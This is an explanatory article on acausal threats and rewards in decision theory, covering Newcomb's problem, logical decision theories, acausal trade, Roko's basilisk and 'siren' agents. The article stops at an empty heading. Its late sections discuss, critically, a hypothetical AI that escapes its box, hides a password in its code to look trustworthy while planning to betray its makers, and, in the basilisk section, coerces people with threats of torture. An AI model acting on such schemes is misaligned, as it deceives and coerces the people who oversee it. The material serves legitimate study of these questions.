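# Acausal threats and temptations in decision theory: basilisks, sirens and related agents

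## How an agent can influence others by being predicted

An agent has acausal influence when it affects another agent's choice through prediction or shared reasoning, with no physical signal between them. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, company or machine) ought to choose. The influencer is the agent that threatens or rewards, and the target is the agent whose choice the influencer wants to change.

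A basilisk is an influencer that punishes targets who do not do what it wants. For example, a ruler who is not yet born might search the archives and imprison everyone who foresaw her rise and did nothing to help. Someone alive now who correctly predicts this may start helping, although the ruler does not exist and has sent no message. A siren is an influencer that rewards targets who do what it wants, whether or not complying is good for them overall. The future ruler would be a siren if she instead used the archives to find everyone who helped her and paid them a fortune. Someone who predicts this may give up a career and friends for the money and end up worse off overall.

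In both stories, the ruler comes to power after people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing or rewarding them is expensive and can't change what they did. A ruler who considers only the consequences of her next act would do neither, and anyone able to predict her would know this and ignore the threat or offer. The rulers can therefore influence people in the present only if they will punish or reward them even with nothing left to gain. Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about whether a rational agent would do this, mostly by discussing a puzzle about two boxes.

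### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it roughly as follows. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

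The chooser in Newcomb's problem is in the same position as the basilisk and the siren, because someone else has already acted on a prediction of what she will do. Leaving the $1,000 on the table is like paying out the siren's fortune. Both cost money and gain nothing at the time, but those who do them have usually already benefited from being predicted to do so.

If she takes one box, there is a 0.99 probability that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, so her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she has a 0.99 chance of $1,000 and a 0.01 chance of $1,001,000, so her expected winnings are $11,000. This is how evidential decision theory (EDT) compares the options. Under EDT, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world if she learned she had done it.

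The predictor can be far less accurate than that. At accuracy p, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These are equal at p = 0.5005, so the EDT agent takes one box at any accuracy above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because $1,000 is so small compared with $1,000,000. By EDT's reckoning, giving up the $1,000 is worthwhile if the million is more than a tenth of a percentage point likelier to be there when she takes one box than when she takes both.

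Causal decision theory (CDT), on which an agent chooses the act whose physical effects are best in expectation, leads to the opposite choice. Let q be the chance that the opaque box is full. The predictor has left, so the chooser can no longer change q. Taking only the opaque box is therefore worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A competent predictor can follow this argument too, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the CDT agent usually gets only $1,000.

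*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Many one-boxers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this too simple, because two-boxers fully expect to get only $1,000, which critics tend to miss, and still think it best to take both boxes.

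Nozick also described a case that poses a problem for one-boxers. A man does not know whether his father was S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to baseball, but he reasons that choosing academia would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no choice of career can change who the man's father was. If it is a mistake to choose an act because it would be good news here, a one-boxer has to explain why doing so is sound in Newcomb's problem. Some defenders of EDT answer that the man's preference for academia is already evidence that S was his father, so the choice itself adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case about smoking and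 note that a version of EDT repaired in this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Predictors with a 99% record are rare, but the puzzle can arise without them. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Now suppose the players are exact psychological copies of each other, so they will weigh the same considerations in the same way.

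A CDT agent defects because she cannot affect what happens in the other room, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be excellent evidence that the copy is cooperating too, and both leave with $1 million.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is the two-box puzzle over again, once for each prisoner. Each gets a million if and only if the other passes up a thousand, and a replica's decision serves as a forecast of one's own. It makes no difference whether the forecast comes before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nor must the replica be exact. The 50.05% threshold carries over, so two people who think only slightly alike may already be in a Newcomb problem, and Lewis remarked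 that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". (He would defect himself, however close the likeness.)

A target may be able to predict a basilisk or siren simply because both work through the same argument and reach the same conclusion. The target does not need a brain scan of the influencer or a record of its past conduct, so many more agents could act as basilisks or sirens.

### Logical decision theories

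A copy and a gene are both correlated with what an agent does, and EDT by itself does not distinguish between them. Yudkowsky and Soares do so with an example about calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. Someone who reads the answer off one can be confident about the other, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. The colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink lack this link, since one would still be pink if the other had been green. A copy is subjunctively linked to the original, and so is a predictor that works from an accurate model of the chooser, but a gene is not, because it computes nothing about the choice.

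Logical decision theories build on this link. Under their common rule, as stated in Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem*, an agent decides as though she were choosing the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone computes or predicts it. She takes one box, cooperates with her copy, and becomes an academic in Nozick's story.

The family has three main theories. In timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed, the agent adds a node for her algorithm's output to her causal model, and that node affects both her act and the prediction of it. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent also chooses without first updating her beliefs on what she has observed. Functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares, is the most fully worked out. In FDT, the agent asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome, and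 treats everything that depends on that function as varying with its output.

To apply FDT, an agent must work out what would follow if a fixed piece of mathematics had a different result, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) concludes that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents would find out what they need to know. The answer is clear enough for exact copies, but nobody knows it for a stranger who reasons somewhat similarly. Most of the interesting influencers would be strangers.

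### Choosing a policy

These theories also differ from EDT when both boxes are transparent, and this difference matters more for the two rulers than anything so far. The predictor now fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the chooser, on seeing the million there, will still leave the $1,000. On seeing the million, a CDT agent takes both boxes. This time an EDT agent does too, because leaving the $1,000 would give her no further evidence that the million is there. The predictor foresees this, so agents of either kind nearly always find the second box empty, and their expected winnings are about $11,000. Someone who had bound herself in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever the million was there could expect $990,010.

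An agent can get the same result without binding herself if she chooses policies instead of acts. A policy is a rule that specifies what she does in every situation she might meet. She works out which policy would have been best, ignoring what she has just seen, and then does what it prescribes, even when that act is a pure loss. MacDermott and colleagues stress that she must both choose a policy and ignore what she has seen when choosing it. If she picks the best policy given what she now sees, she will still take both boxes.

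Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure, but a life is at stake. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent has no reason to pay, so she cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the lift. She is in effect a harmless kind of siren, because the driver helps her in expectation of a reward that she gains nothing by giving once she has arrived.

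MacDermott and colleagues work out what each type of agent does. The table below gives four of their six combinations. "Do" marks an intervention, in which the agent imagines setting a variable directly and lets only that variable's consequences change.

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | expected value given do(act) and what she has observed | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
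| EDT | expected value given the act and what she has observed | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT over policies | expected value given do(policy) | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | expected value given do(policy), counting logical as well as physical consequences | one box | one box | cooperate |

An agent's policy causally affects a predictor that has studied it, so even a causal reasoner will take the predictor into account when choosing a policy. The agent's policy doesn't affect a copy in another room in this way. Their policies come from a common source, and intervening to change the agent's policy would leave the copy's unchanged. An influencer who chooses policies on purely causal grounds can therefore have a reason to follow through in order to influence targets who have examined its policy, but not to influence targets who merely think as it does.

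This makes the rulers look less foolish. A ruler who decides each act separately, after reading the archives, sees only the cost of the prison. If she had instead chosen her policy as a whole, she would also count the help she gets from people who foresaw it, and the policy may be worthwhile even if every punishment under it is a waste.

### Acausal trade

Acausal trade requires both agents to predict each other, whereas in the stories so far only one side predicts. The LessWrong wiki entry *Acausal Trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, with no communication and perhaps no direct evidence that the other exists.

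In a slightly simplified version of the entry's example, one agent values computing time and another values space. The first lives in a region with plenty of space and little time, and the second lives in one with plenty of time and little space. Neither can reach the other. If each runs its region for the other's benefit, both get more of what they value than if each had pursued only its own values.

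The agent that wants time has a reason to give something up only if it predicts that somewhere there is an agent that wants space and would return the favour. That partner must also be able to predict the first agent. If the partner's conduct does not depend on what the first agent would do, the first agent's generosity cannot affect whether it receives the favour. The partner's prediction also answers the objection that either party could take the benefit and keep its own resources, because a good enough forecast of an agent includes any last-minute change of mind.

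LessWrong lists several ways an agent could predict a stranger in another region. The agents might know each other's source code, know that they are built alike, or simulate each other. An agent might also work out in the abstract what a powerful agent with a given goal would do. This last method gives only probabilities, so a trader has to discount the return accordingly. Suppose a favour means giving up c in the hope of a return worth g. For an agent that counts the correlation between its choice and the other's as a reason to act, the favour makes sense only if the return is more likely by over c/g when the agent does the favour than when it does not. In Newcomb's problem that margin was a tenth of a percentage point. In a trade where the return is worth ten times what the agent gives up, it is ten percentage points, which is hard to reach when forecasting an agent that may not exist.

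*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies the purest version, in which agents with different values cooperate across parts of a large universe that have no causal contact. An agent that cooperates thereby gets evidence that others like it are cooperating too. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem in which the agents are unsure who else is taking part. In several toy examples, the gains from trade fall as an agent becomes less confident that the other exists. The agents must also settle on the same deal without communicating. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, but Treutlein finds that it is sometimes unstable because a subgroup can do better by breaking away.

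### Cases with a causal step and cases with none

The rulers who search the archives influence people only partly acausally. A person's help, or lack of it, leaves a record that the ruler later reads and acts on, which is an ordinary causal process. The only acausal link comes earlier, where what the person expects of the ruler depends on what the ruler would do. Roko's basilisk, the best-known case, is usually told with a causal step of this kind, since its influencer exists in the target's future.

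Only one prediction is needed here, the target's prediction of the influencer. The influencer does not have to predict anyone, because it can observe what the target does. Following CDT does not automatically protect the target. If she is convinced that the ruler will punish idlers, she expects idling to cause her punishment, which gives her an ordinary reason to avoid it. Any doubts she has must be about whether the ruler would actually carry out the punishment.

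The ruler could instead be in a part of the universe that can never exchange signals with ours. She cannot consult an archive, so she must predict the target just as the target predicts her, as in acausal trade. She also cannot imprison anyone here, so she has to act on something in her own region that the target cares about. That is less far-fetched than it sounds, since people do care about strangers they will never meet and about the long dead, as LessWrong points out. But the target's choice now has no effect on the ruler, so a CDT target can ignore her completely, even while accepting that she exists and would follow through. Either of the two predictions could also fail.

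### The reply from causal decision theory

Many philosophers think that all talk of influencing a predictor, or a copy, confuses causing something with being a sign of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as the contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness. Cooperating with a copy is auspicious because it is correlated with good outcomes, but it does nothing to produce them. On this view, the chooser in front of the boxes controls only whether she gets the extra $1,000.

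One-boxers ask why two-boxers are so poor if two-boxing is rational. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It wasn't in the box when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Anyone can set up a world that pays people for bad reasoning, but the payments don't make the reasoning good. More recently, in *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer argue that the mark of rationality is creating wealth over the long run, rather than having it. The one-boxer may have more wealth, but she chose not to take an available $1,000.

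Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could reward bad reasoning. For example, it might pay only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, but nobody would adopt that rule as a decision theory for that reason. They reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they reason, and that anyone can take one box. This seems right, but it does not show that taking one box achieves anything once the predictor has gone, which is what the causal theorist denies. Lewis judged the argument a standoff because each side can hold its position consistently, and the one-boxers' wealth counts in their favour only for people who already accept their idea of rationality.

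Causal and functional decision theorists disagree less about dispositions than about acts. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, because the disposition then helps cause the million to be there. She still considers the later act of taking one box irrational. She can also accept much of the rulers' influence, since if people today can truly forecast a ruler, their conduct will vary with the sort of ruler she will be. The two sides disagree about what the ruler should do once she has the open archive in front of her and an order to sign. If she reasons by CDT and nothing binds her, she will not sign, and nobody who can forecast her has reason to fear or court her. If she reasons by FDT, she may well sign, provided that the benefits of a policy of signing outweighed its drawbacks.

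## Roko's basilisk, step by step

In July 2010 a writer known as Roko put a future AI in the ruler's place in a post on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. People there discussed timeless decision theory and plans for making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky had proposed that such an AI should aim for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which means doing what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The Singularity Institute, a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to bring about such an AI, and some LessWrong readers donated to it.

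Roko's post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", was about these donors. The day before, he had written about how hard it was for them to give all they could without guilt over neglecting their families. Now he suggested that the AI they were funding might punish them for giving too little. In the main paragraph, reprinted in Caldwell's *Roko's Basilisk* (2018), he wrote that the AI may have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (threats of human extinction or permanent ruin) and gave less than their entire disposable income. Fear of punishment would bring in more donations and make a good future more likely. That future might be wonderful for people who had ignored the whole subject, and hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help.

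Roko's idea had precursors. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, another LessWrong writer, Stuart Armstrong, had introduced the term "acausal blackmail" that March, and people at the Singularity Institute, where Roko was an intern, were already discussing something similar. This account should be read with some care because RationalWiki is hostile to LessWrong and became part of the story. But Roko himself mentioned in his post that someone at the institute was having nightmares about the idea.

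### The premises

The post is dense, and some of the argument came out only in the comments. Set out in order, it needs roughly these premises:

1. A very powerful AI will exist one day, and it will pursue CEV.
2. It will wish that it had existed sooner.
3. Some people alive now can help to bring it about sooner, and can predict how it will treat them.
4. These people will help more if they expect it to punish them for not helping.
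5. The AI will reason by a logical decision theory, so it will carry out a good policy even when the benefits all came before it existed.
6. It will be able to punish the people concerned.
7. By its own values, the gain from arriving sooner will outweigh the suffering that it inflicts.

The conclusion is that the AI will punish those who knew and did not help.

The AI's benevolence gives it a reason to hurry. More than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that could have saved them would count each day's delay as a disaster. If fear of punishment brought its arrival forward by one day, and it then had to punish a thousand people who had not been frightened enough, it would have saved 150 lives for each person it punished. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but called it the sort of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

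People precommit by binding themselves before the other side acts, as when a general burns the bridges behind an army. Roko's AI cannot have "precommitted" in this sense, because it does not exist until after the donors have decided. Roko's argument therefore requires an AI that acts as though it had bound itself beforehand, as an agent that follows UDT or FDT would.

Punishing the donors is simple if they are still alive when the AI arrives, as Roko's main paragraph seems to assume. If they have died, the AI would have to simulate them and punish the simulations. The threat then works only on people who care what happens to a simulated copy, perhaps because they think the copy would be them. RationalWiki treats this as essential to the argument, but it matters only if the donors die before the AI arrives.

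### Alice and Bob

The decision theory is easier to follow with two agents. Alice makes a choice now, and Bob is a program that will first run many years later. Each knows the other's source code. Bob wants Alice to leave him money, and he can make her suffer if she doesn't. In the usual telling he also rewards her if she pays, which would make him partly a siren, but the threat is enough to show how the argument works.

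Suppose that paying costs Alice 10 and is worth 10 to Bob. Being punished costs Alice 100, and punishing her costs Bob 1.

If Bob follows CDT, his threat fails for the same reason as the ruler's. Punishing Alice would cost him 1 and could not put money in an empty account. Alice can see in his code that he won't punish her, so she keeps her money. Vowing revenge would not help Bob, since he could do so only after she has decided.

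A Bob who follows a logical decision theory reasons differently. Alice predicts what he will do by working through his code, so in effect the same computation runs twice, once in her head and once in Bob. When he decides what his program should output, he counts the effect on her prediction as well as on his later action. If the output is "punish her if she hasn't paid", Alice must choose between losing 10 and losing 100, so she pays. Bob gains 10 and loses nothing, because he never has to carry out the threat.

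That calculation assumes that Alice is someone who gives in. But Bob knows her code too, and she may have a policy of her own:

| | Alice gives in to threats | Alice never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes non-payment | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice −100, Bob −1 |
| Bob never punishes | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Alice never gives in, Bob does better by not threatening her, and then neither of them loses anything. If Bob punishes refusal whatever her policy is, Alice does better by giving in. Knowing each other's code doesn't settle which of them should adapt to the other. Roko's argument assumes that Alice will adapt, but nobody has shown that an agent who follows a logical decision theory would.

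So far Alice has been certain that Bob will exist and follow through. If she thinks the probability of this is only p, her expected loss from keeping the money is 100p, so paying is worthwhile if p is above 10%. A harsher punishment lowers this threshold. If she would lose 10,000 instead of 100, she should pay at any probability above 0.1%. This is why people often compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of hell is reason enough to live as a believer. Roko mentioned a probability of 1%, at which the punishment has to be more than a hundred times as bad as the sacrifice for giving in to be worthwhile.

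Real donors are also worse placed than Alice because they have no code to read and can only reason about what an AI of this kind would probably do. Roko's argument therefore requires an AI that treats their reasoning as depending on its own choice, even though nothing it does can physically affect that reasoning. CDT rules this out, even for an agent that chooses whole policies.

### Why it matters who has heard the argument

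A threat can influence only people who expect it. The AI would gain nothing by punishing a medieval farmer, because no policy it adopted could have changed what he did. The same is true of most people alive today. Roko put the chance of punishment at essentially zero for a random person who would casually dismiss existential risk as nonsense.

Roko wrote of donors who knew about existential risks, but his argument applies only to those who have also thought of the punishment, either by working it out themselves or by reading someone like him. A donor could know a great deal about asteroids and pandemics without suspecting that an AI might punish her, and punishing her would be as useless as punishing the farmer. Roko added that giving more out of fear might not make a donor safe, since the AI would want to threaten just the sort of person who thinks that way.

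Reading the post therefore seemed to put the reader in danger, and RationalWiki reports that some commenters complained of this. One LessWrong user was reminded of "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Langford called the image a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. People often called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post" until another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The name at first referred to the argument, since a basilisk in Langford's sense is information that harms whoever takes it in, but people now use it for the AI as well.

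If people are exposed to the threat only by knowing about it, they also have a reason to stay ignorant. Someone who half suspects that studying existential risk leads to a threat of torture may prefer to work on another cause. Premise 4 does not account for these people. An AI that wanted to exist sooner would have to weigh the loss of helpers it scared away against the money its threat extracted from those who stayed.

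### What Roko concluded

The trick in Roko's title was an inexpensive way for individual donors to escape the threat. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor firmly resolves to give any lottery winnings to AI research, then buys a ticket. In some branch she wins and donates the money, and Roko thought that this would count as keeping her side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure". It is hard to see why the trick would satisfy the AI, because lotteries pay out less than they take in. Averaged over all branches, buying the ticket raises less for AI research than donating its price would.

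Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that pursues CEV. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) recounts an exchange from the comments, in which Gerard objected that threats of torture were more likely to make a mob storm the Singularity Institute than to bring it more donations. Roko agreed, saying he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that would prevent an AI from punishing or threatening people working to reduce existential risk.

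Roko argued that if people built an AI to pursue CEV, it would torture some of those who had tried to help. He thought this outcome intolerable, so he opposed building it. Many later accounts reverse his conclusion and present the argument as an appeal to serve the AI, or even to send money to the people who hoped to build it. RationalWiki introduces it as a futurist Pascal's wager that suggests people should accept certain ideas about AI or pay for their development. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes a dilemma over whether to help bring an all-powerful AI into existence, when refusing might lead to eternal punishment. Bensinger explains that these accounts confuse "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q".

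The misreading has some basis, since Roko did mention that donors might give more to avoid punishment, and his lottery trick is advice for people who take the threat seriously. But Bensinger points out that nobody who reports fundraising with the argument has given an example. He also thinks the difference matters because extorting money with a bad argument is much worse than owning a blog where someone else once posted one.

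### Which premises the objections attack

Someone who finds the conclusion absurd need not blame CEV, as Roko did, because any of the premises could be the false one.

The best-known objection is to premise 5. Once the AI exists, punishing anyone wastes resources, so an agent following CDT wouldn't do it. Other critics accept that an agent could follow through on such a policy but deny premise 4, arguing that people can refuse to respond to threats and so leave the AI no reason to make them. Gerard's mob is another objection to premise 4, since frightened people might fight the AI instead of funding it.

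Yudkowsky rejected premise 7 because he thought it obvious that an AI pursuing CEV would never torture people for failing to help it. He also doubted the part of premise 3 about prediction, since he did not think any human could model a superintelligence in enough detail. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, disputes the other part of that premise. If a simple early AI improves itself over many generations, people today will have contributed only remotely to the final result, and Stross compares blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

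Premise 1 faces a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods. For every AI that would punish people who failed to help it, one can imagine another that would punish those who did help, and there may be no reason to think either more likely. According to RationalWiki, Roko himself made this criticism in 2020. Premise 6 is open to doubt where it relies on simulations, since many people do not believe that a copy of them would be them.

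### The ban and the publicity

Yudkowsky replied to Roko on 24 July 2010, calling him an idiot and telling readers not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive. He deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from LessWrong until October 2015. In an August 2014 Reddit comment, quoted by Bensinger, he wrote that he had been shocked that someone would believe he had found an idea that would get people tortured and then promptly publish it. He added that he had never thought Roko was right about CEV and that it had been foolish to shout at him. His 2010 comment sounds more alarmed. In it he said the ban was meant to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to follow through. The two accounts are compatible, because he also said in 2014 that he had worried some other version of the argument might work.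 Even so, readers in 2010 could easily have concluded that he believed Roko.

The ban made the argument famous. LessWrong users could not explain their views on their own site, so RationalWiki became the main source on the affair, and its editors received emails from distressed readers. In July 2014 *Slate* ran an article headed "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and in 2018 the press returned to the story when a pun on the name brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler 2018) discussed the argument as a form of implicit religion, a secular commitment that takes a religious shape. Bensinger writes that other commenters promptly rejected the argument, though much of the coverage assumed that LessWrong users believed it. Some people were still upset. Roko left the site, and later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about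 any of these ideas". A 2016 survey asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents were self-selected, so the true proportions may differ, and those who felt anxious did not necessarily believe the argument.

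## Sirens: agents that reward predicted compliance

Roko's argument works much the same way if the AI offers rewards instead of punishments. Suppose the future AI gives a large reward to everyone who helped create it and leaves everyone else alone. Anyone who predicts this has a reason to help, and anyone who refuses is no worse off than if the AI had no such policy.

Paying still costs Alice 10 and is worth 10 to Bob, but now Bob offers her a reward worth 15 to her that costs him 4. If both do their part, Alice gains 5 and Bob gains 6. As before, the plan fails if Bob follows CDT, because once he has the money, he would lose 4 by rewarding Alice and gain nothing. If he follows a logical decision theory, he may well reward her. According to LessWrong's page on Roko's basilisk, several decision algorithms can follow through on acausal promises as well as threats, by the same methods that allow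 cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Alice has much less to worry about with a siren than with a basilisk. She loses nothing by turning down a siren, however stubborn Bob is, whereas she loses 100 if she never gives in to threats and Bob punishes her anyway. She also has no reason to wish she had never heard of him, and she can tell her friends about the offer without putting them in danger. A siren also avoids a problem with Roko's AI, which might frighten away some of the people it needed.

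Doubt weakens both kinds of influence equally. If Alice thinks the probability that Bob will exist and reward her is p, helping is worthwhile only if 15p is more than 10, so p must be above two thirds.

### Other names, and Armstrong's siren worlds

These agents have no settled name. Most discussions treat them as parties to acausal trade, and some writers call them reverse basilisks. "The Reverse Basilisk" is also the title of a May 2022 LessWrong post by Dunning K. The word "siren" comes from the creatures in Greek myth whose singing lured sailors.

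Stuart Armstrong, who introduced the term "acausal blackmail", used "siren worlds" for a different problem, in which people choose a disastrous future because it looks good. Suppose an AI searches through a huge number of possible futures and shows people the ones that look best to them. Some futures will look wonderful in every respect people check but have a dreadful feature that they miss. The harder the search selects for appearance, the more likely it is to find one of these. The AI would not need to simulate the future in detail, since an accurate but selective description could mislead people just as well. Unlike the sirens in this section, Armstrong's case involves no promise of a reward and no prediction of whether anyone will comply.

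### Rewarding the builders

The most discussed siren is an AI that rewards those who built it. The argument for expecting a reward is roughly that people will help if they have good reason to think the AI will reward them, so the AI is better off if they have such a reason. They can have one only if the AI really will reward them, so it will.

This reasoning is consistent, but so is the opposite case, in which the AI rewards nobody, nobody expects it to, and nobody helps. The argument shows that both sides could gain from the arrangement, but not that they will arrive at it.

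The builders resemble shareholders, who put in money now and expect a return later, except that courts can enforce shareholders' rights but could not force a sufficiently powerful AI to reward its builders. The builders might instead design the AI so that rewarding them is one of its goals. The arrangement would then be an ordinary causal one, because the AI would reward them as a result of how they built it. Decision theory matters only if the AI's goals don't by themselves give it a reason to favour its builders.

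A benevolent AI might be reluctant to favour its builders. If it cares about everyone equally, it would rather give its resources to whoever needs them most. It would reserve some for its builders only if the promise of a reward had brought in enough help to justify doing so, much as Roko's AI would have to weigh the suffering it caused against the lives it saved.

The many-gods objection applies to sirens too, since one can imagine an AI that rewards people for obstructing it. People have a reason to build an AI that rewards its builders and no obvious reason to build one that rewards its opponents, so the two are not equally likely. This only partly answers the objection, because many different AIs could reward their builders, and someone who works on one may get nothing from another.

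### Paying before or after

Newcomb's predictor is a siren if it wants people to leave the $1,000. It rewards people it predicts will comply and gives the others nothing extra. Unlike the future AI, it pays in advance, so by the time the chooser reaches the boxes, only she can still go back on the deal, by taking both.

The timing of the reward determines who has to trust whom:

| When the siren pays | Whose conduct the other must predict | Who could gain by cheating |
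|---|---|---|
| Before the target acts, as in Newcomb's problem | The target's | The target |
| After seeing what the target did, as with an AI that repays its builders | The siren's | The siren |
| Without ever observing the target, as in acausal trade | Both | Both |

If a siren pays in advance, a CDT target therefore takes the money and does nothing. She may still work for a siren that pays afterwards if she is convinced it will pay, because then her work causes her reward.

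### Good bargains and lures

A siren that keeps its word may still leave people worse off, but some of its bargains are good ones. Suppose a retired engineer has savings she doesn't need and correctly predicts that a future AI will give early donors ten extra years of healthy life. She donates because she values those years far more than the money, and she would do so again after thinking it over. This siren leaves her better off by her own values.

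Suppose that a siren promises a recovering alcoholic a lifetime's supply of whisky. He does what it wants, receives every bottle, and loses his marriage and his health to drinking. The siren was honest with him, but it offered a reward that he found hard to refuse and, by his own values, should not have accepted. If he foresees this, he can try to bind himself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens and survive.

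This kind of lure depends on weakness or error. Someone who knew all the consequences and always acted on her own values would turn down any bargain that left her worse off than refusing would. But a siren can lure a group of such people into disaster. Suppose it wants 1,000 villagers to help flood their valley. It offers each helper something worth 100, but each helper's work does damage worth 1 to every villager, including herself. A villager gains 99 by helping, whatever the others do. If they all help, each receives 100 and loses 1,000, so each is 900 worse off than if the siren had never made its offer.

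The villagers are in a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players. If they all reason alike and know it, they could refuse together, each choosing as though she were choosing for everyone. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". He illustrated it with a game, described on LessWrong, in which twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars. A player gets the money only if nobody else asks. If all twenty follow the same rule, the best rule is to ask with a probability of one in twenty, and even then somebody wins only about 38% of the time. Reasoning alike would help the villagers more, because they only need to all refuse.

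### When an AI with alien goals would pay

The discussion so far has assumed that the siren keeps its side of the bargain. Some people hope that even an AI that cared nothing for humanity would do this, leaving its makers a share of the universe in return for having created it. Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, argued against this in an October 2022 post on LessWrong. He thought that people had confused following a logical decision theory with being kind.

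An agent that follows one of these theories takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the contents depend on what she will do. If someone fills the boxes without predicting her choice, she takes both. She also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever she does.

Soares applies this to an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Its makers have locked it in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. He thinks a real superintelligence would manipulate them into letting it out, but he sets this aside to see whether the bargain would work.

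The makers study the AI and can't tell whether it would keep its promise to give them half the universe. They put the chance at 50%, so their expected share is a quarter. They expect less from the next AI that somebody builds, so they let this one out. Much later, when the AI is about to turn the universe into paperclips, it considers whether they would have kept it locked up if it had been going to betray them. They would not, because a treacherous AI would have looked the same to them. The AI therefore keeps everything, since keeping its promise would halve the number of paperclips and would not have made its release any more likely.

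Let s be the share of the universe that the AI has promised its makers, and let d be the probability, given all it now knows, that they would have refused to release it if it had been going to cheat. If its policy is to keep its promise, it gets 1 − s. If its policy is to cheat, it gets everything with probability 1 − d and is otherwise never released. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile only if d is greater than s. For the makers to get half the universe, there must be a better than even chance that they could have told an honest AI from a treacherous one and would have acted on the difference.

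Soares agrees that an AI that would really give the promised reward has an incentive to make its mind easy to read, since it would gain by proving its honesty. But he thinks it has a stronger incentive to look honest while planning to cheat. It could hide a password in an obscure part of its code and deal honestly only with partners who can find the password. Other superintelligences would then trust it, and it could still cheat its makers.

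Soares thinks that if the makers could understand the AI well enough to rule all this out, they would hardly need to bargain, because they could use the same understanding to build an AI that wanted to help them. This seems plausible, but checking that an AI will keep a particular promise could be easier than designing one with good values.

### Asking for less

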